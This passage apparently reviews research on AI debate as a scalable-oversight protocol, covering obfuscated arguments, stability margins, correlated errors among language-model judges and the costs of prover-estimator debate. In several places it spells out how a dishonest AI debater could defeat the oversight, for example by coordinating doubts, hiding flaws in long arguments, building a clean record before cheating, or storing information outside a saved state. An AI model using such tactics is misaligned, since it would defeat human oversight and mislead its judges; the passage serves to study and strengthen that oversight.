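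The loss could be large. Barnes and Christiano note that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could verify. Experts rely on concepts that shorten their reasoning, and they trust those concepts because of long experience. Without them, the same reasoning can become a long chain of steps, and an error in any one could invalidate it. An AI system's knowledge may be hard to verify for the same reason.

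In terms of complexity theory, they argue that if the honest debater has only the computing power of an ordinary efficient algorithm, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. These are the questions where a prover gives the judge one written proof, which the judge checks using random choices. The original result covered all of PSPACE.

The first of two hopes Barnes sees is that the problem is rare in practice. It may be hard to build obfuscated arguments for arbitrary claims, or honest debaters may usually be able to find compact, stable arguments for what they know. Barnes finds it easy to come up with counterexamples to the latter claim and cites one of Christiano's, unsupervised translation. A model might learn to translate a language from a huge body of text without ever seeing a translated sentence. Its reasons for choosing one word over another would depend on many small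 regularities in the text, which no short argument would convey.

The second hope is for a protocol that recognises when the debaters can quickly find the faulty part of an argument. If the argument's structure matches the debaters' own understanding, so that they would quickly see which branch was wrong, their failure to find a flaw is good evidence that there is none. It is very weak evidence if they wouldn't know where to look. The judge would need to tell these situations apart, even though the two arguments look alike as written.

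This condition is stricter than provability. For example, a primality test can prove that a prime number has no factor in any of ten intervals. But if the number were composite, the test would show only that some interval contains a factor, not which one, so this argument fails Barnes's condition. The proof that the test is reliable does better, because debaters who understand the mathematics can judge each lemma quickly.

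Nobody has built a protocol of the second kind. Barnes expects that it would still miss some of the knowledge models contain, since there may be no human-understandable argument for some of it. But it would let people trust large, unstable arguments whenever the debaters could navigate them.

Li and colleagues' lower bound does not rule this out. Their proof treats the second debater and the judge as a single checker, which can learn about human judgments only by querying them. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could do better by using the second debater's ability to solve the same problems as the first, or by exploiting the first debater's computational limits. Barnes's hope depends on such abilities.

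### The replies and the "proof advice" test

Irving agreed with Barnes, and thought the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, so researchers had little reason to study such arguments in detail. Irving proposed running more debates with human participants and building datasets that probe for the problem.

Barnes wanted the judges in those experiments to be well informed, engage deeply and reach the right answer almost every time. Many studies test only whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. That requires a large number of debates, so each one has to use few resources and stay shallow, and long arguments that could hide a flaw are unlikely to come up.

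Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), questioned whether the new protocol changes so little. Many people who knew about obfuscated arguments may not have realised that these arguments threaten only completeness, and the result should be significant news to them. Pfau also expects language models to keep transferring what they learn on checkable tasks to looser questions. On this view, debate has to make that transfer more reliable with acceptable overhead, rather than establish every answer from scratch.

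Pfau proposed "proof advice" problems to find out how often stable arguments exist. The debaters can see a textbook's proof of theorem X, but the judge can't, and the question is whether that proof uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater can present a different proof of X that is correct but uses unusual techniques, so checking the mathematics doesn't settle the question. The debaters have to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer, as a researcher would when advising a colleague on what to try next.

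This is a good test because the experimenters can look up the answer, while Lean would not help the judge because it would accept both proofs. It is also a hard test for advocates of voting. Pfau admits that it is unclear what independent evidence would look like here. If honest debaters won such debates reliably, that would support Barnes's first hope. If they lost, it would suggest that stable arguments cannot support much of the advice people want from AI systems.

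### Unstable steps that no one can avoid

Even an argument with plenty of evidence usually has a weak point. UK AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* states that most computations in practice will include at least one unstable step. Its example is elaborating the problem before presenting the evidence, where a mistake may make everything after it worthless.

The majority vote over 99 papers has such a step, because someone had to decide which papers belong to the literature and that a majority of them should settle the question. If the concern is whether a drug works in children, but most of the papers studied adults, support from 66 of the 99 may give a stable answer to the wrong question.

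The theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters know the rule for breaking a claim into subclaims, so neither can be mistaken about it. UK AISI calls this assumption unrealistic for debates in natural language, where people can disagree about what a question means.

A designer could instead make the interpretation its own subclaim, so that the answer is yes if the interpretation is right and most of the papers support the claim. Under the 2026 definition of stability, this adds only 1 to ρ, raising it from 3.9 to 4.9 for a literature with 66 supporters. If each of three levels has such a step, the factor by which a dishonest estimator can shrink its error roughly doubles, from 58 to 116.

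Defending the new subclaim is the harder part. A judge may be able to confirm a simple reading of the question directly. Otherwise the prover needs a stable argument for that reading, and perhaps only one person knows what the question was supposed to mean.

An accidental misreading will probably do less harm than one a system makes deliberately to reach a particular answer, but the definition of ρ does not distinguish between them. UK AISI conjectures that preventing only intentional mistakes would require weaker stability, and invites researchers to make this precise.

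A related proposal would guarantee honesty instead of correctness. The present theorems allow a debate to output anything when a question has no perfect answer. UK AISI would like the debate to return the model's genuine best guess. It tentatively defines this as meaning that no small procedure with access to the debaters' abilities should be much better than chance at telling correct runs of the argument from incorrect ones. A model could then be wrong about an unstable question, but not in a way it could easily have noticed.

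## Whether errors can line up

Voting makes an argument more reliable only if the pieces of evidence rarely fail together. If they share a hidden flaw, the vote can return the wrong answer. Even when the evidence is sound, a dishonest estimator can assign probabilities as if the pieces tended to fail together, which can make an honest prover lose a debate it should win.

### A flaw shared by all the evidence

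Suppose 25 checks support a claim, and each is wrong 1% of the time. If they fail independently, the majority is practically never wrong. Now suppose all 25 read the same data file, which is corrupt 1% of the time, and they are wrong exactly when it is corrupt. Each check is still wrong 1% of the time, so testing them individually would not reveal the problem. But they are all wrong at once, so the majority is also wrong 1% of the time, and adding more checks of the same file would not lower that rate.

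The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* applies this to Theorem 8.3, the 2025 result on voting over independent evidence. If all the pieces of evidence share a flaw that occurs with probability p, the chance of a wrong vote stays at p no matter how many pieces there are, instead of falling exponentially.

Even a small amount of shared error makes a majority vote much less reliable. If a tenth of each check's 1% error rate comes from a common source, the majority is wrong at least 0.1% of the time, about 100 times as often as a majority of just five independent checks.

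A shared weakness doesn't always make the majority wrong, though. *Odds Law* (2026) considers pieces of evidence whose errors are independent given a common factor, such as the difficulty of the case. As the number of pieces grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the chance that this factor makes each piece more likely to be wrong than right.

Suppose one case in ten is hard, and each piece of evidence is right 95% of the time in the other nine. If each piece is right 60% of the time in hard cases, a large enough vote is almost always right. If each piece is right only 40% of the time in hard cases, a large vote gets nearly all of the hard cases wrong, so about 10% of its verdicts are wrong. A judge who tested single pieces would see little difference, because their average accuracy is 91.5% in the first case and 89.5% in the second.

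### The effective number of votes

Correlation measures how strongly two pieces of evidence tend to fail together, with 0 meaning no tendency and 1 meaning that they always do. Suppose n pieces have the same error rate, and any two have correlation c. We record each piece as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and write v for the variance of that number. The share of wrong pieces then has variance

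(n × v + n(n − 1) × c × v) / n² = v × (1 + (n − 1)c) / n.

Among m independent pieces, the variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)c).

With a correlation c of only 0.01, 100 pieces are worth about 50 independent votes, and 1,000 are worth about 91. Adding more pieces can never raise this above 1/c = 100. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) found similar limits for numerical estimates with correlated errors.

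This ceiling assumes that c stays the same as evidence accumulates. Pivato (2017) proved in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* that a suitable voting rule still converges on the right answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. Suppose 200 laboratories each run five checks, and checks from the same laboratory always fail together while different laboratories fail independently. The 1,000 checks then count as 200 independent votes. Adding 200 more laboratories would double that number, but more checks from the existing ones would add nothing.

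The effective number of votes describes how much the share of wrong pieces varies. It doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that the same pairwise correlations can go with very different majority accuracies. To see how, take pieces that are each wrong 10% of the time and have a correlation of 0.2:

- In 36% of cases each piece has a 28% chance of being wrong, and in the rest it is never wrong. A large majority is then always right.
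- In 10% of cases each piece is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, and in the rest it has a 5.5% chance of being wrong. A large majority is then wrong in 10% of cases.

Negative correlation between errors can be useful. The same paper reports that Ladha (1992) showed a majority can become more accurate when different groups of voters tend to err on different occasions. A designer might therefore look for evidence that fails under opposite conditions, such as one test that is too strict and another that is too lenient.

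### How often language models make the same mistakes

In an AI debate, language models may both collect and check much of the evidence. If different models make different mistakes, a designer could get independent votes by asking several of them.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two large sets of multiple-choice answers to measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

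A panel of judges can therefore be much weaker than its size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6.

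All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, 22 percentage points below the majority in Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

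Some of the items were ambiguous, so a model's disagreement with the annotators may have been reasonable. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes. Differences in item difficulty explained 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% when Kohli measured difficulty more finely.

Newer models share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared small open-weight models with some of the most capable commercial ones as judges picking the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

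*SynthAVE* (2026) measured the same thing for 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked labels for online shopping, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured it for three models that answered 568 forecasting questions.

| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
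| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading commercial models | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 model and prompt combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 models | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The last figure in the table follows from the formula. For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* puts the typical correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

Voting can still help when the number of effective votes is low. The panel in *SynthAVE* was more accurate than any of its members. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

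Adding weaker models makes a panel more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six commercial models with five small ones, which raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The combined panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three-model panel of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

If the 125 pieces of evidence in a three-level argument were all model judgments with a correlation of 0.39, they would count as only about 2.5 independent votes. Different kinds of evidence, such as a test result, a server log and a page of documentation, may fail together less often than models answering the same question. But a dishonest prover would try to make the errors coincide, and nobody in these studies was doing that.

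### What a judge could check

A judge can measure shared errors on questions with known answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 items.

Detecting rare flaws takes far more examples. If a shared flaw appears in one case in 1,000, a judge must examine about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Theorem 8.3 assumed that each piece of evidence is wrong with probability at most ε/(4n), where n is the length of the question. For n = 1,000 and ε = 1%, that limit is one in 400,000. Ruling out a more frequent shared flaw with the same confidence would take about 1.2 million cases.

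The forum post suggests using a prover's past debates to estimate the error rate e of its evidence and the correlation c. When the pieces are interchangeable, a standard inequality limits how often a very large vote can go wrong:

chance of a wrong majority ≤ s / (s + (1/2 − e)²), where s = c × e × (1 − e).

If e is 1% and c is 0.01, the limit is about 0.04%, which may be acceptable. If e is 10% and c is 0.2, the limit is about 10%, so voting guarantees no more than a single piece would. A protocol could refuse to rely on a vote when the limit is too high. The post concedes that a patient prover could build a clean record before cheating.

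The worst flaw for a given correlation makes each piece only slightly more likely to be wrong than right. This is enough to swing a vote among many pieces, and it is harder to see in the correlations than a flaw that makes every piece wrong.

When the correct answers aren't known, little can be learned from agreement, because 25 sources that say the same thing may have reached the truth separately or copied the same mistake. Questioning the human judge can't verify that the sources are independent, so someone has to know how the evidence was produced, for instance who collected the data and whether two analyses used the same file. In the 2025 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how a judge would establish this in general.

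Using people instead of models doesn't remove the problem. UK AISI points out that human judges' biases are highly correlated across people and over time. It asks whether debaters could debate independence as another subclaim. According to the forum post, this risks a regress, since the evidence in that debate might also share a flaw.

For some evidence, a judge can at least remove the most obvious shared source of error. If every check depends on one data file, new measurements are more useful than another hundred checks of the file.

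### Coordinated doubt

The estimator can assign probabilities as if the failures were coordinated, even when the evidence is perfectly independent. Suppose a majority vote over three copies settles a true claim, and each copy has its own evidence. If an estimator gives each copy a 5% chance of being wrong and treats the copies as independent, it gives the majority a 0.7% chance of being wrong.

Two of the copies could instead be wrong together 7.5% of the time, with each of the three pairs equally likely. Each copy belongs to two of the pairs, so it still has a 5% chance of being wrong. But the vote is then wrong 7.5% of the time, more often than a single copy.

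The June 2025 definition of stability excluded this pattern because it limited each subclaim's conditional probability of being wrong, which had to stay within ε whatever had happened to the earlier subclaims. In the example, if the first copy is wrong, the second has a 50% chance of being wrong, far above 5%. The July 2026 definition allows the pattern because it limits only the marginal probabilities, meaning each subclaim's overall chance of being wrong.

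A small example under the 2025 rules shows how conditional probabilities can cause trouble. Suppose a dishonest prover's main claim is that two subclaims are both true, when exactly one is false and neither debater can tell which. An honest estimator should give each subclaim a 50% chance of being true and the main claim a 0% chance.

Under the 2025 rules, the protocol drew a simulated outcome for the first subclaim using the estimator's probability. The estimator then had to give a probability for the second subclaim, assuming that outcome. An honest estimator had to call the second subclaim certainly false if the draw was "true", and certainly true if the draw was "false". But the draw was unrelated to which subclaim was really false, so these certain answers were wrong half the time.

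The prover could always challenge the second subclaim and bet against the estimator, profiting from an average error of 50 percentage points without knowing where the flaw was. If the debate instead continues from the marginal probability of 50%, the prover can't predict the direction of the error and gains nothing.

This protects the honest estimator, but it also prevents an honest prover from challenging how a dishonest estimator coordinates its doubts. The protocol can't simply ban coordination, because the honest estimator in the example must coordinate its doubts to say that exactly one subclaim is false.

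The change also makes stability harder to achieve. The main theorem of 2025 required a ρ of 1/2. Under the 2026 definition, ρ is at least 1 for any argument that some set of errors could overturn, because those errors might occur together with probability ε.

### Why ρ equals fractional block sensitivity

Limiting only the marginal error probabilities makes ρ equal to fractional block sensitivity, which is defined using weights on sets of subclaims whose joint failure would change the verdict. The proof uses the fact that any joint distribution of errors gives each such set some probability of being exactly the set of wrong subclaims. Dividing these probabilities by ε gives the weights.

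Each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, so the sets containing it have a total weight of at most 1. The weights of all the sets add up to the chance of a changed verdict divided by ε. Conversely, multiplying any permitted weights by a small enough ε gives a permitted pattern of errors. The largest possible total weight is therefore both ρ and the fractional block sensitivity.

Fractional counting can change the sensitivity when sets overlap. Any two wrong copies out of three overturn a vote, and the three possible pairs all overlap. Counting only sets that don't overlap would give the vote a sensitivity of 1. Fractional counting also allows a weight of 1/2 for each pair, since each copy belongs to two pairs, and the total is then 1.5. This is also the ratio of 7.5% to 5% in the example.

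### What voting does to a conjunction

The following calculation applies the 2026 definition to voting. It is not a result from the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

Suppose an argument needs w claims to be true, and a vote over κ copies settles each claim, where κ is odd. All the copies are in fact true. To change the verdict, an opponent must overturn one of the votes, which takes (κ + 1)/2 wrong copies. The opponent picks one of the w votes at random and then picks that many of its copies at random. The verdict always changes, and each copy is wrong with probability

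(κ + 1)/(2κw).

No pattern does more damage. There are κw copies, so if each is wrong with chance at most ε, the expected number of wrong copies is at most κwε. Every changed verdict uses up at least (κ + 1)/2 of them. Therefore

ρ = 2κw/(κ + 1).

Without voting, κ is 1 and ρ is w. For ten claims, with each copy wrong 5% of the time, the results are:

| Copies of each claim | ρ | Verdict changes: independent errors | Verdict changes: worst coordination |
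|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 15 | 7% | 75% |
| 5 | 16.7 | 1.2% | 83% |
| 9 | 18 | 0.03% | 90% |

Voting greatly reduces the damage from independent errors but increases the damage from coordinated ones. Using three copies instead of one triples the number of places where an estimator can assign uncertainty, but only doubles the number of failures needed to change the verdict. As the number of copies grows, ρ approaches 2w, so voting can almost double the instability.

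The effect compounds over several levels. A dishonest estimator that denies a true conjunction of ten claims must put a 10% doubt on each claim. With a vote among three copies of each claim, a doubt of 6.7% per copy is enough. After three levels, the doubt shrinks to one part in 1,000 without votes and one part in 3,375 with them, so voting leaves the honest prover even less to challenge.

This may be why Theorem 8.3, which puts votes beneath conjunctions like this one, dropped out of the July 2026 version.

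### Redundancy that still works

Redundancy lowers ρ under the corrected definition when the conclusion can still hold after losing a substantial share of the evidence. Backing up each link in a chain doesn't achieve this, because a few failures are enough to break one link, and one broken link breaks the chain.

The next table compares four ways to use 30 true subclaims, each with a 5% chance of being misjudged. For each way of using them, ρ is 30 divided by the smallest number of misjudged subclaims that would change the verdict.

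| Arrangement | Failures needed | ρ | Verdict changes: independent errors | Verdict changes: worst coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten links, each backed by a vote of three | 2 | 15 | 7% | 75% |
| Three complete ten-step arguments, of which two must hold | 2 | 15 | 35% | 75% |
| Thirty lines of evidence, of which 24 must hold | 7 | 4.3 | 0.06% | 21% |
| Thirty lines of evidence, of which 16 must hold | 15 | 2 | almost never | 10% |

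Repeating the whole argument is no more stable than backing up its links, because one bad step ruins an argument, so two bad steps in different arguments change the verdict. The last two arrangements are much more stable, but they suit only some questions. Thirty studies can support a drug even if several are flawed, but a contract with ten essential passages isn't sound if only eight of them are.

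Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that people who combine scientific studies often check for this kind of robustness by dropping each study in turn and seeing whether the conclusion changes. This test catches only the most fragile cases. If 51 of 99 papers support a claim, the majority survives the loss of any single paper, yet ρ is still 25.5. A more demanding test would drop whole groups of studies, starting with those that share a laboratory, a dataset or a method.

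## How the protocol sets a margin, and what it costs in training signal

Dropping groups of studies shows how fragile an existing argument is. The designer of a prover-estimator debate has to decide before seeing any argument how much fragility to tolerate, because every reward to the debaters depends on ρ, which sets that tolerance.

### One debate, step by step

The rules below come from the July 2026 version of the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Suppose the question is whether most of 300 studies find that a drug works, 200 of them do, and the debate goes three levels deep.

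The prover first answers yes, and the estimator gives a probability that yes is correct. A random draw that neither debater controls turns this probability into a yes or a no. The prover gets a small reward if the draw matches its answer. If the estimator gives a probability of 70%, the prover gets this reward 70% of the time.

Each of the three rounds then has six steps:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's last probability was too low, too high or about right.
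2. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw picks one combination, and the decomposition turns it into a verdict of 1 (true) or 0 (false).
5. The prover receives a consistency reward, which may be negative, and the estimator receives the opposite amount.
6. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round. The estimator's overall probability for that subclaim becomes the number in dispute.

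The consistency reward is

stake × direction × (verdict − last probability),

where the direction is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". Suppose the estimator gave the main claim a 40% chance, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 90%. A prover that said "too low" earns half the stake on average. Since the prover must name the direction before it sees the new probabilities, it profits only if it can predict the estimator's errors.

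After the last round, the judge checks the chosen subclaim directly, and the judge's answer replaces the drawn verdict. This is the only human judgment in the debate. The prover must supply the evidence for this check without any record of the debate, so it can't tailor the evidence to whichever subclaim was chosen.

The stakes start out tiny and grow by a factor of ρ at every step:

| Payment | Stake if ρ = 4 | Stake if ρ = 11 |
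|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1/256 | 1/14,641 |
| Round 1 | 1/64 | 1/1,331 |
| Round 2 | 1/16 | 1/121 |
| Round 3 | 1/4 | 1/11 |
| Judge's check | 1 | 1 |

### Why the stakes grow by a factor of ρ

Suppose the designer sets ρ to 4, and every step of the honest argument really has a ρ of 4. The honest prover says that the estimate for a true claim is too low, and always picks the subclaim where the estimator is furthest from the truth. This table shows its average earnings against four estimators:

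| What the estimator does | Opening | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Judge's check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 1/256 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/256 |
| Denies the main claim, then tells the truth | 0 | 1/64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/64 |
| Denies the main claim and stays consistent to the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Opens truthfully, lies in round 1, then tells the truth | 1/256 | −1/64 | 1/64 | 0 | 0 | 1/256 |

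In the third row, the estimator's answers are always consistent, so the consistency rewards are zero. Its error has shrunk to 1/64 by the judge's check, but the stake there is 1, so the prover still receives 1/64. If the estimator denies the main claim, it avoids losing 1/256 at the start but loses four times as much later, at whatever point it gives the true answer.

In the last row, the prover loses money in round 1 and gets it back in round 2. This always works if the designer has set ρ correctly. If the estimator's largest error on any subclaim is e, it can shift the verdict by at most ρ × e, so it gains at most stake × ρ × e. The prover then picks the subclaim with that error. The stake there is ρ times higher, so the error is worth the same amount. If the estimator hides part of the error by misjudging the next set of subclaims, it creates a new error at a higher stake.

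An estimator's best strategy against an honest prover is therefore to tell the truth, which leaves the prover with the opening payment. This guarantees the prover a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels.

### Setting ρ too low

The designer chooses one value of ρ for all questions and levels, but the prover still chooses how to argue. If it knows one argument with ten essential steps and another that rests on a two-thirds majority, a ρ of 4 gives it a reason to use the second. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect training to teach provers this preference.

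Some provers won't have a stable alternative. Suppose every level of a true argument is a conjunction of ten subclaims, so its ρ is 10, but the designer has chosen 4. An estimator that denies the main claim can shrink its error to 1/1,000 over three levels. The judge's check then gives the honest prover a reward of only 1/1,000, about a quarter of the guaranteed 1/256.

The estimator can do more damage by opening truthfully and then lying afresh in every round. Each time, it says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. An honest prover that keeps saying "too low" receives

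1/256 − 1/64 − 0.9/16 − 0.9/4 + 0.1 ≈ −0.19.

That loss is nearly 50 times the reward the prover was supposed to get. If the designer had set ρ to 10, the same lies would have left the prover with exactly the 1/10,000 that the theorem guarantees.

The prover could limit its losses by saying "about right" in every round, which scores zero either way. But then it would also score zero against an estimator that denies the main claim at the start.

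A low setting still doesn't make dishonesty profitable, because soundness holds for any ρ.

### Setting ρ too high

A high ρ protects more arguments but reduces the reward for all of them, including the most stable. If every question could be argued with a ρ of 4 but the designer chooses 11 to be safe, the guaranteed reward falls from 1/256 to 1/14,641, a factor of 57.

Multiplying all the payments by 57 wouldn't restore the signal, because it would multiply the noise from the later payments equally. Suppose a prover in training bets at the judge's check that an estimate of 90% is too low, when 90% is right. It gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, so its average gain is zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If every debate ended like this, it would take about 24,000 debates to distinguish an average reward of 1/256 from zero with reasonable confidence, and about 77 million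 for 1/14,641.

The estimator also has to be more precise. At a ρ of 4, improving a prover from 98% to 99% correct raises the soundness bound on its average reward by only 1/25,600. If η, the error term in that bound, is larger than this, it can hide the improvement. The theorem on correct answers at equilibrium therefore sets η to ε/ρ^(d+1), where ε is the accuracy the designer wants.

The estimator's size grows as 1/η². This table shows the size for three levels, with ε at 1%. The second column is the narrowest majority that a given ρ allows, calculated from the earlier formula linking ρ to the margin.

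| ρ | Narrowest majority | Guaranteed reward | η | 1/η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1/16 | 1/1,600 | 2.6 million |
| 4 | 66.7% | 1/256 | 1/25,600 | 655 million |
| 11 | 55% | 1/14,641 | 1/1,464,100 | 2.1 trillion |
| 51 | 51% | 1/6,765,201 | 1/676,520,100 | 4.6 × 10^17 |

Going from a ρ of 4 to 11 multiplies the estimator's size by about 3,300.

### Where the estimator's cost comes from

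The 1/η² comes from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof that a good estimator exists. They start with an estimator that gives every combination of answers the same probability. If some simple test built from the prover's abilities can tell the estimator's estimates from the truth, they adjust the estimates in the direction the test indicates. They repeat this until no such test succeeds by more than a small amount δ. At that point the prover can't predict the estimator's errors, so it can't exploit them.

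With q subclaims in a round there are 2^q combinations of answers, and the process takes on the order of 2^q/δ² adjustments. Since δ has to be somewhat smaller than η, halving η roughly quadruples the number of adjustments. Computing with all the combinations brings the total size to the order of

q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²,

where n is the length of the question.

Nobody could carry out these adjustments, because each one requires the true answers. The proof shows only that an estimator of this size exists, and training still has to find one.

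### Compared with checking everything

An argument with q subclaims per step and d levels has q^d claims at the bottom, so 20 subclaims per step and three levels give 8,000. Doubly-efficient debate requires the debaters to write all of them out. In naive recursion, where no probabilities guide the choice of subclaim, a second debater that can't tell where the flaw is reaches it by chance in about one debate in 8,000.

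Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a useful training signal requires on the order of ρ^d debates, instead of q^d. When d = 3, ρ^d is 64 for ρ = 4 and 1,331 for ρ = 11.

Debate compares less favourably once the estimator's computation is counted too. That computation grows with depth d as ρ^(2d), compared with q^d for the full argument, so debate takes less computation for deep arguments only if q, the number of subclaims per step, is greater than ρ². This means more than 16 subclaims when ρ is 4, and more than 121 when ρ is 11. But the factor 2^(3q) is about 10^109 for 121 subclaims. When ρ is 4 and ε is 1%, debate takes less computation, according to the formula, only for arguments more than 100 levels deep, whatever the number of subclaims.

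No practical debate will go that deep. But the formula is an upper bound, and a trained network might estimate probabilities well at a tiny fraction of this size. Only experiments could show whether it does, because the theorem guarantees little about debates of realistic size.

### A protocol without probabilities

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that avoids most of these drawbacks. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims and answers yes or no to each. It loses immediately if those answers don't support its verdict. The second debater then calculates the ρ of this step from the answers, and the prover also loses if ρ exceeds the designer's limit.

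If the step passes, the second debater picks the next subclaim by a weighted random draw, like the earlier one between the signature and the witnesses. The draw has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false answer. After d levels, the judge checks the last claim, and the prover wins if its answer was right.

A dishonest prover gains nothing by exaggerating its margin. If it claims all 300 studies are favourable, ρ falls to 2. But if there is no majority, at least 150 of its answers are false, and the draw selects one of them at least half the time.

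The second debater only has to understand the argument's structure well enough to calculate the weights. This is easy for a majority vote, where the debater picks each supporting study with equal probability. An irregular rule could be much harder, because the calculation has one constraint for every set of errors that would change the verdict, and 99 subclaims can have up to 2^99 such sets.

The protocol still depends on strong assumptions. It requires a form of provability that Li and colleagues call solvability. Both debaters and the judge must also agree in advance on the rule that combines the answers, and a person must be able to confirm that the subclaims settle the claim under that rule.

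In return, the protocol gives stronger guarantees. An honest prover with a suitable argument wins every time, and a prover that gives a wrong answer loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d on every question. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other debater does.

Prover-estimator debate relies instead on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. The right estimator depends on the prover it faces, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable when neither debater has to keep up with the other.

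### What the new protocol still costs

With three levels and a ρ of 4, a lying prover may still win 63 of 64 debates. With a ρ of 11, it may win 1,330 of 1,331. To catch a lie with 90% probability, the judge needs up to 147 runs in the first case and 3,064 in the second. In general, the number of runs grows as ρ^d × log n if the chance of missing a lie must shrink as questions get longer. This is fewer than the q^d checks of an exhaustive search whenever ρ is well below q, which is a much easier condition to meet than ρ² being below q.

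Li and colleagues call the protocol instance-optimal. Their lower bound applies to each question separately, whereas many lower bounds in computer science show only that some question of a given kind is hard. If every step of the argument has a ρ of at least 4 and there are three levels, a judge who wants to be right 90% of the time needs at least 52 answers from human judgment. The protocol uses 147 runs with one such answer each, which is within a factor of three of that minimum.

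The lower bound treats human judgment as a black box and assumes that the questions at the bottom are all different. If ten subclaims reduce to the same question, one answer settles them all, however high ρ is. The bound also applies to a particular argument, so a prover that finds a more stable argument for the same conclusion can get below it.

The designer must still fix the limit on ρ beforehand, and this limit decides which arguments are acceptable and how many runs are enough in the worst case. It has a smaller role than in prover-estimator debate, where the choice of ρ sets the size of every payment, so a cautious choice weakens the signal even for very stable arguments. In the new protocol, the chance of catching a lie at each step depends on that step's actual ρ. A prover that uses a two-thirds majority at all three levels has at least a 1 in 64 chance of being caught per run, even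 if the limit is 11.

### How little the judge has to read

The number of debates and the computing they require are separate from how much the judge must read in each one. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies only the reading, measured as the number of bits of the question and of the debaters' messages that a judge must look at to reach the right verdict.

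The main method is cross-examination. One debater writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation, and the other points to a step that is wrong. The judge reads the step's number, its stated result and its two inputs. For a computation of s steps, that is log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million steps. No method can do much better, because if an answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must read at least about 20 bits. Letting the judge choose what to read at random reduces this by at most a few bits.

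This works even for extremely unstable questions. For example, the question of whether a million-bit list contains an odd number of ones has a ρ of a million, since changing any bit changes the answer, yet the judge needs only about 25 bits. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues' lower bound, which would require on the order of a million queries.

The difference is what the second debater knows. In cross-examination it has unlimited computing power and sees the whole input, so it can always point to the error. Li and colleagues assume that the debater can learn about human judgments only by asking for them. The February paper leaves open how much a judge would have to read if the debaters had realistic computing power. Its result therefore makes the judge's reading an unlikely bottleneck, but does not show how hard it is to find the step the judge should read.

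*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of cost in a working program. Its protocol uses a single untrusted prover. The verifier returns the prover to a saved state before each question, so its answers can't depend on the other questions. This guarantee fails if the prover can store information outside the saved state.

This protocol also relies on a margin. The result must stay the same when up to a share ε of all the judge's answers change, and the verifier needs on the order of 1/ε answers. For the vote with 200 favourable studies out of 300, 1/ε is about 6. This is slightly worse than the ρ of 4, because ε is a share of all the studies, including the unfavourable ones.

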